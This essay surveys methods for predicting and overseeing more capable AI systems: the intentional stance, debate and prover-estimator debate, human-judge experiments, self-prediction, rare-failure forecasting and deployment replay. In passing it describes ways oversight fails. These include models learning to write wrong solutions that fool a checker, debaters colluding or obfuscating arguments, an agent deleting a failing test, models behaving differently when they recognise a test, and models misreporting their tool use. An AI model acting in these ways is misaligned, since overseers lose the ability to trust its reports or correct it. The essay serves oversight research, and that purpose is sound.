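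A person may also recognize a move as likely without being able to find it, as when grandmasters did better at solving AlphaZero's positions after studying examples. In chess, the argument still holds, because a person who could reliably recognize Deep Blue's choice among 30 legal moves could play it. Recognition matters more when there are too many options to list. An overseer might correctly predict which of three program designs an agent will choose without being able to come up with any of them, but only if someone or something first gives them the list.

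How well an overseer can predict a more capable system also depends on the way in which it is more capable. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is better in some way that speed alone does not provide. If a system is only faster, a person with enough time could work out any one of its decisions but could not keep up with all of them. A system that thought a million times faster than its overseer would have more than 11 days of thinking time for each second the overseer had.

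Overseers can also predict a system's behavior from what it can't do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. An overseer can trust such a prediction more when people understand the limits involved well. An overseer can fairly safely predict that an agent with no network connection won't send an email, but can be much less sure that the agent won't talk an employee into sending one, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to persuade a person.

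The argument may not apply in very simple settings. Anyone who has worked out perfect play in tic-tac-toe can predict a draw against any opponent who also plays perfectly, however intelligent, and can always tell which moves are mistakes.

Most AI systems are better than their overseers at some tasks and worse at others. Language models, for example, fail some questions that people find easy. An overseer might be unable to predict the database code an agent writes, but still predict how it words an apology to a customer. As Arbital points out, a system can also be unpredictable while being less capable than a person overall, because it might search for solutions in places where people find it hard to look.

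### The intentional stance

Goal-based prediction is the obvious method when an overseer can't follow a system's steps. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett compared it with two other ways to predict a chess computer. From the physical stance, a person predicts what the machine will do using its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume it will follow its program as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, they treat it as if it had beliefs and desires, and ask which move would be most rational.

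Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that a human opponent's best hope was the intentional stance. The opponent did not have to decide whether the computer really had beliefs, since the predictions would be the same either way.

*True Believers* describes how to predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system should believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it should want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires according to those beliefs. For example, a coding agent that has just read an error message naming a file should believe that the fault is in that file and want the test to pass, so it will probably open the file.

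This method can skip a huge number of steps. Dennett imagines a person and a Martian who both overhear a woman on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The person predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian, who knows only physics, can make the same prediction but has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way.

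The predictions are usually less exact than this suggests. Dennett concedes that the intentional stance can't predict exactly which stocks a trader will buy, although it may support a confident prediction that the trader will not buy utilities today. It can also fail if the predictor is wrong about the system's goals or information, if several actions are equally reasonable, or if the system has a flaw that makes it act irrationally. Dennett added that prediction can fail because the predictor is worse than the computer at finding the best move, which anticipates the argument about Deep Blue.

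### Being right about goals and competence

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident that they will reach the airport. To justify that confidence, the visitor has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

Greater capability makes outcomes easier to predict only to the extent that overseers know the agent's goal. If the friend secretly wanted the visitor to miss the flight, the friend's driving skill would make the visitor's prediction worse, because a skilled driver would be more likely to succeed than a clumsy one. If an overseer is 80% sure that an agent has a particular goal, and only that goal would lead to the expected outcome, the overseer can't be more than 80% sure of the outcome, however capable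 the agent is.

Chess is an unusually favorable example because the rules define winning and Deep Blue's programmers built it to win. Nobody writes a language model's goals into it this way. Overseers mostly infer them from its instructions and past behavior, and it is easy to find a goal that fits behavior they have already seen. Dennett jokes that a lectern could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that. Likewise, thinking of a model as eager to please is useful only if that description predicts what the model will do in new cases.

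Dennett also observes that when such a prediction fails, people revise their view of what the agent knew or wanted before they question whether it is rational. This is often reasonable, but it is another way to explain away failures. That would be harder if overseers wrote down beforehand a behavior that the supposed goal would rule out.

Even a correct prediction of the outcome may leave out how the system will reach it, which may be what the overseer most needs to know. A visitor may correctly predict that a friend will get them to the airport on time without predicting that the friend will run three red lights. Similarly, an overseer who correctly predicts that an agent will free up disk space has not predicted which files it will delete.

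### Putting oneself in the system's place

People predict one another partly by imagining what they would do in the other person's situation. Philosophers and psychologists call this account simulation theory. The method works best when the two people are alike. People also tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they would, a bias known as the false-consensus effect.

Overseers have less reason to expect an AI system to think like them than to expect this of another person. An overseer who would be ashamed to delete a failing test may not consider that an agent could do it. They may also expect the agent to notice an unstated wish that any colleague would notice.

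Dennett's version of goal-based prediction requires fewer assumptions. Dennett argues that to apply it to creatures on another planet, we would have to assume that they perceive, act and reason, but not that they share human attitudes or pleasures. An overseer could likewise ask what would serve a model's apparent goal, ignoring what a decent colleague would do. This should bring to mind options such as deleting the test.

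However, the overseer still has to use their own reasoning to work out what would serve the goal. Yudkowsky's guesses for Kasparov and Mr. G were identical because both were guesses about what Yudkowsky himself would play. Overseers could check for this by asking whether they would predict the same action from a much weaker model. If so, they are probably predicting what they would do themselves, or something so obvious that any system would do it.

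### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents the argument as a formal impossibility result in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its final goals.

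This is the chess argument again, and it shows only that a person can't predict all of the system's decisions unaided. It leaves open whether they could predict most of them, or any particular one. The subtitle of the version Yampolskiy published in 2020 has the same limit, since it refers to predicting "all actions of a smarter agent". Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance, and that people can often predict a system's overall behavior without knowing the steps.

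The proof also relies on the idea that anyone who can predict a decision can make it. This is true in chess, where anybody can move a piece. It is less clear for a system whose advantage lies in speed or access to information, because a person may be able to predict what it will do with one document and still be unable to read a million a day.

Yampolskiy cites two results from computer science in support. The first, Rice's theorem, states that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavior. People can still prove facts about a particular program, such as one that prints a single word and stops. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a research center at Cambridge, makes a related objection to another paper's impossibility argument, suggesting that similar reasoning could apply to all programs. The other result is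 Stephen Wolfram's claim that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. But Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some of these programs become predictable when one ignores the small-scale details.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but this does not follow from the proof, because safety may not depend on knowing the exact actions. If every command an agent issues has to pass through a filter that blocks deletions, anyone who has checked the filter can predict that the agent won't delete a file by that route, even if nobody can predict its next command. Yampolskiy could reasonably answer that nobody can list every harmful action in advance, let alone build a filter for each. That is a good reason to doubt that any system is perfectly safe, but it would apply to a system of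 ordinary ability too.

A stricter filter would make the agent easier to predict but stop it from doing some useful things. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman system would make it clearly less capable than one without them, and that competition would therefore favor the more dangerous systems. If Vinge is right, people could build systems with predictable limits but would be under constant pressure to remove those limits.

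## Oversight by checking small steps instead of predicting the whole

Overseers who can't predict what a system will do may still be able to check what it has done. But when the work is too complex to predict, they often can't check it either. Some scalable oversight methods therefore split the check into small steps, so that nobody has to keep all of the work in mind.

### Many short human judgments

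Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a method called amplification, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as automating a person's basic judgment and then amplifying it. Researcher Beth Barnes explained the steps on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then splits a larger task into pieces and gives them to the model. Developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together, and then repeat the process. If every task splits into four, seven rounds of splitting produce a model that imitates a hypothetical team doing 16,384 small tasks.

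This works only if people can split hard problems into parts that make sense on their own. The research organization Ought tested this idea, known as factored cognition, with human volunteers. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a 2018 experiment in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns. Each programmer saw only the notes and code that earlier programmers had left.

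The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The comparison is rough because the players spread their time unevenly and had little practice at working this way. One problem went through 41 players without a solution, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody found. A participant recalled that reading the earlier notes sometimes took the full ten minutes. The same person made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

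Ought (2020) then tried splitting up the checking instead of the work. Experts read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. They supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, such as one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

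| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the passing marks after seeing the data. With other passing marks, accuracy in the last row fell as low as 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Still, under the best settings, the method rarely accepted a false claim. Its main fault was rejecting true ones, as we should expect when one failed step is enough to reject the whole argument. If judges correctly pass each valid step 90% of the time, a true claim with four steps is accepted only 66% of the time.

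### How a debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which a person checks only one path through an argument. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

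Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example that would apply to overseeing a coding agent. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a specific input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

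Neither debater has to list every argument for and against the change. If the reviewer had a better objection, they should have used it, so the result of one line of argument is evidence about all the others. This is only good evidence if both debaters are skilled, because a weak reviewer could miss the real bug and lose the debate even though the program doesn't work.

### What the complexity theorem promises

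Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single AI system supplies a solution for the judge to check, the judge can handle the class NP. With a debate, the judge can handle PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation took.

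Suppose the debaters disagree about how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which takes about 40 rounds. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and whether the last number is prime.

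The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final question. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, not a prediction about people. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Their protocols need only a polynomial number, but require the debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. For the coding example, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the program works.

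Irving and colleagues also tested a simple debate in which the judge, a neural network, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. Making debaters commit to an answer early therefore helps the judge, because a liar can't change its answer to fit the pixels revealed.

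### A worked example with 16,384 steps

Suppose an argument rests on 16,384 basic steps. A debater divides it into four claims that together support the conclusion, then divides one of those into four, and so on. Since 4⁷ = 16,384, it takes seven levels to reach a basic step. A judge who follows one path reads 7 × 4 = 28 of the 21,844 statements below the conclusion.

People can hold roughly four chunks in working memory, so a judge who reads four statements at a time has little room left to remember the claim they are meant to support. Dividing each claim into two statements would leave more room, and the judge would still read 28 statements, but over 14 levels. Dividing each claim into 128 would take only two levels, but the judge would have to read 256 statements, 128 at a time.

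A statement also counts as one chunk only if the judge already knows the ideas in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that ends with a dispute over whether "the free functor from **Set** to **Group**" is unique. The inference is short, but a judge who doesn't know these terms has to remember each one as a new item.

In this ideal debate, the judge's errors don't compound as they do in mental simulation. The debaters agree on most of the statements, so the judge rules on only one disputed point. If the debaters couldn't predict which points the judge would get wrong, a judge who rules correctly on 95% of such points would decide 95% of debates correctly, however many levels the debates had.

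### Judges who err on small claims

Debaters may be able to predict which steps a judge will get wrong. If the judge is wrong about just 1% of the 16,384 basic steps, a dishonest debater could win on any of about 164 steps, and needs to find only one and steer the debate there. A judge who does well on randomly chosen claims could therefore do badly on the ones a skilled opponent chooses.

People also make systematic mistakes. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. Ought's judges tended to believe whatever claim they were shown, and usually gave even false claims more than a 50% chance of being true.

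*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a guarantee that accounts for checkers' errors. Anyone who uses the method has to supply limits on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. This is more realistic than assuming a perfect judge, but an organization that measures its judges on ordinary cases could underestimate how often they fail against a debater who is looking for their weak points.

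### Steps that make sense only together

Some evidence loses its meaning when split into pieces. In one of Ought's examples, the false claim was that a film's characters were high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only these could reasonably believe the claim. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was spread across the text, so no short quotation could show it.

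The same problem made some true claims hard to support. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film experimental without using the word. No single sentence is strong evidence, but the two paragraphs together make it clear. Judges also overlooked missing evidence. Ought counted nine false claims that passed under one choice of settings, and in eight of them the judges did not notice that part of the claim had no support.

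An agent might copy a customer list on Monday, open a new account on Tuesday and send a large file on Wednesday. Each step may have an innocent explanation, so an overseer who checks them separately could miss the connection. A debater could point it out, but the judge would still have to consider all three steps together, and a larger pattern might involve thirty. Debate reduces what the judge has to remember only when the debaters can narrow the dispute to a small claim.

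### Flaws that no debater can locate

Debate can also fail when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano identified this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem arose naturally in experiments.

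They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors efficiently on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but the honest debater has to dispute one without being able to tell which is false.

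In the 16,384-step argument, an honest debater who had to guess at every level would reach a single hidden flaw only once in 16,384 debates. The judge would usually check a correct step, so the flawed argument would look much the same as an honest one. The judge can't reject a long argument just because the opponent says it must contain a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest opponent could say this about any argument.

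### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to address this problem. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find a flaw. Alice chooses one subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this at each level, and a person judges the final claim. Alice gains when she correctly identifies the direction of Bob's error, and gains more when the error is larger.

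Suppose one of Alice's four subclaims is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 75% is too low, she wins 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. If all four subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she wins 0.25 every time with the same bet. Bob can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without locating the flaw, but he loses if he casts doubt on an honest argument that Alice understands.

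The guarantee for honest provers has two main conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up. Her argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

where ρ is a number that should be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. Overturning this majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

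A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is much less stable for its size. With four necessary subclaims at each level, ρ is also 4, the highest possible value for four subclaims. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. For the seven-level argument, this is 1/4⁸, or 1/65,536. To keep a dishonest prover from earning that much, Bob's computation has to grow with the square of 65,536, about 4.3 billion. By these formulas, checking all 16,384 steps would take less computation.

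The method is more promising for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. But Bob's effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, and going from four to eight subclaims multiplies the relevant part of the formula by about 8,000. A prover who can't find a stable argument will lose even when the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. Their result is a mathematical proof about idealized debaters, and its final step still relies on a person being right.

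### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In early experiments, short debates in 2022 did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about a story, but longer ones in 2023 did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports three explanations from the 2023 researchers: their debates were longer, their judges could not read any of the story, and their judges could ask questions.

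*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, while a team led by Kenton got more mixed results without this advantage. Irving and colleagues had suggested giving debaters extra information as a substitute for greater intelligence. This substitute is imperfect because a debater can share a hidden fact by quoting it, but may find it much harder to share an ability.

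In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views on the disease and half were skeptical. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised the participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The single adviser did so badly because judges tended to believe it. The published counts imply that judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept it.

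The comparison also depends heavily on the adviser being wrong half the time. If people trusted a more reliable adviser to the same extent, consultancy would match debate's 70% once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time. Debate is therefore most valuable when an overseer has reason to think a system may be arguing for something false. It may be a poor choice for everyday questions that the system usually gets right.

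In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

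The gain from debate is statistically significant, but more than half of its lead over the gain from consultancy comes from the debate group's lower starting point. After the sessions, the groups were only nine percentage points apart. People who read a debate were wrong about 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is far too often for an overseer approving dangerous actions.

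Pooling people's answers and giving confident judges more weight helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% in the study by Carro and colleagues. Letting people discuss the debate afterward did not improve accuracy. Across the debate and discussion groups, people were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. An organization could choose to act only on these confident judgments, but they made up just 28% of the total.

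Replacing people with weaker AI judges did not reliably work. When the judges were not told what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%.

### When the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models of different strengths play four games against one another, then fitted lines relating each model's success to its general Elo rating. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is rated 400 points above its overseer, allowing for a chain of intermediate models in which each oversees the next.

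| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites this result as showing that debate had the highest success rate of the four methods. But a judge who tossed a coin would choose the correct side in half of the debates, so the estimate for debate is barely better than guessing. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

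The trend within debate is more encouraging. Stronger judges did better on most of the question sets, while stronger debaters were no better at winning. If this pattern holds, people might not become easier to fool as debaters improve. But all the judges were models. Developers can train a better model to judge the next generation, whereas human judges don't improve at the same rate. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

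### Training models to write solutions people can check

Developers can also try to make each solution easier to check. In a prover-verifier setup, one model writes solutions and a weaker checker decides whether to accept them. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), cited by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, used this approach to make models' answers more legible. A legible solution might define its terms, show the intermediate results and avoid steps that require the overseer to remember details from several pages earlier.

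A model trained against a checker may learn to convince it instead of writing correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues observed this when they trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. A weaker model read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct, and its decision set the reward. The Gemini model's rewards rose during training, but its accuracy on new problems eventually fell because it had learned to write wrong solutions that looked right to the checker.

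Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. This matters because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic needed limits too. Without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the checker favored long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but this also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated objections. Human judges might have a similar weakness, since people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues also trusted longer explanations more.

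None of this training involved human checkers, so it doesn't show that people would find the solutions easier to check. A safer aim is to have the model provide evidence that is hard to fake. In the coding example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover should supply reliable tests. An overseer can run these tests without following the argument for the program, but must still judge whether they cover the cases that matter.

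### How much anticipation remains

These methods start from an answer that a system has already produced, so the overseer doesn't need to foresee a program before the agent writes it, which is the hardest kind of prediction. Overseers can also judge an action before the agent carries it out, because Irving and colleagues allow debates about proposed actions. If an agent proposes to delete a folder, one debater can claim that the folder holds the only copy of a customer's records. The overseer then only has to check whether there is another copy, without having to anticipate the harm.

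This would be slow if every action needed a debate. At ten seconds per statement, reading 28 statements takes nearly five minutes, so an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would generate about 78 hours of reading. If the overseer held debates only about irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's sample, the reading would take less than 40 minutes. But a person or an automated monitor would have to recognize the irreversible actions in advance.

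Irving and colleagues mainly intended debate for training, and suggested that a trained system could answer without a debate once it is in use. An overseer who relies on this is predicting that the system will stay honest without an opponent, including in situations that never came up in training. Good judgments during training support that prediction but can't confirm it.

Debate is also little help with questions about the distant future. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The same problem arises when they debate whether an agent will misuse a password six months from now, because they can't show the overseer an event that hasn't happened. They can argue about the agent's record and its permissions, but the overseer still has to decide how well the agent's past behavior predicts what it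 will do.

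## Handing the prediction to other models and to statistics

An overseer who has to predict what an agent will do next month can train another model to make the prediction, ask the agent about itself, or use a sample of its behavior to estimate how often something will go wrong. Researchers have measured how accurate these methods are, and the accuracy depends heavily on what the overseer wants to know.

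### Training a model to predict a model

Mayne and colleagues tested predictor models that had not been trained on the models they were predicting, and Poché and colleagues warned that such predictors may simply do the task themselves. A developer can instead train a predictor on records of the target model's behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looking Inward*, and also trained models to predict their own behavior.

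The input was a hypothetical question. For example, the researchers asked a model to suppose it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", and to give the second character of its response. If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They also asked whether the model would answer with an even number or choose the option that made more money. Each model trained on 30,000 such examples, then made predictions on new kinds of task.

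| What the models predicted | Target predicting itself | Another model trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers by Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Short answers by GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B would let a hint or a user's doubt sway it | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Before training, GPT-4o correctly predicted 32.6% of its own short answers, about as many as if it had always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Training improved a model's predictions of itself much more than it improved another model's predictions of that model. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped rising at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

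Binder and colleagues think this is because a model can introspect, meaning it can use information about itself that is not in its training data. In a further test, they changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, although they had not trained it to predict the new behavior.

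*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two models differ. Researchers have not settled the question. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites recent papers with titles as different as "Emergent introspective awareness in large language models" and "Can LLMs introspect? A reality check".

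The last row of the table matters most to an overseer because it covers whether a model gives in to pressure. On this task, the outside predictor did as well as the model itself, and both did far better than the 50% expected from guessing. An outside predictor also has an advantage that accuracy figures don't measure, because a model could misreport its own behavior to mislead its overseer.

Self-prediction failed when the answers were long. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their own response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the relevant property. This may be possible for one word but not for a whole review, since the model would have to compose the review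 before writing anything.

The researchers point out that for short answers, running the model is easier than predicting its output. Prediction is more useful when running the model would be slow or dangerous, as with an agent that works for hours on a live system. But self-prediction has done worst on long tasks like these.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

If a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries that resemble those in real use and sees no dangerous answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But a rate just below 0.3% would still mean nearly 300 dangerous answers in 100,000 queries.

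Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same test by estimating each query's chance of causing a failure. A single trial rarely reveals a small chance, since a model that refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 will nearly always pass. The researchers estimate the chance either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

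They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. Engineers use it to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. It works because the highest values in a large sample tend to follow one of a few simple patterns, even if the rest of the sample is irregular, so the rise in the record within a small sample shows roughly how it will rise in a larger one.

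If Q(n) is the failure probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, the pattern that Jones and colleagues use is

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In the following invented example, k is about 0.3, so the exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query | Source |
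|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But with 100,000 queries in real use, the riskiest one alone would have a 10% chance of causing a failure, and the overall chance of at least one failure would be roughly one in three.

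When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A forecast that accurate can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but not from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, which is more dangerous because low forecasts would falsely reassure developers.

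They also forecast whether any of thousands of developer instructions would make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no instruction in the test had made the model favor the bad option, which is when developers most need a forecast.

The method assumes that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. That assumption can fail if users start giving a model new kinds of work or attackers adjust their requests after seeing its replies. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, and less for some measures, whereas a popular model may answer billions of queries.

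### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can also estimate how a new model will behave by giving it requests that people made to the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for known kinds of bad behavior, such as lying about using a tool, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the researchers measure real conversations in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

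OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers 20 kinds of behavior and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

The method was good at predicting large changes. The researchers compared the replays with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, in 13 cases where a behavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The replays got the direction of change right in 12 cases and the usual tests in seven.

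It did less well against a much simpler forecast, that the new model will behave badly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but no better on average. They were more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. An overseer can make the simpler forecast with no extra work, so the replays are useful mainly as a warning of change.

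The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live system, and estimate that without these differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also report that replays would have revealed this behavior before it first appeared, with GPT-5.1, even though nobody was looking for it at the time.

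Replays are also harder to recognize as tests. Models often recognize conventional tests and may behave differently in them. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled about 5% of both real and replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on 120,000 records of coding agents used by OpenAI's employees. A model that tried to tell real sessions from imitations mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy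 of the code, past tool responses and read-only services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behavior made by replaying internal coding work.

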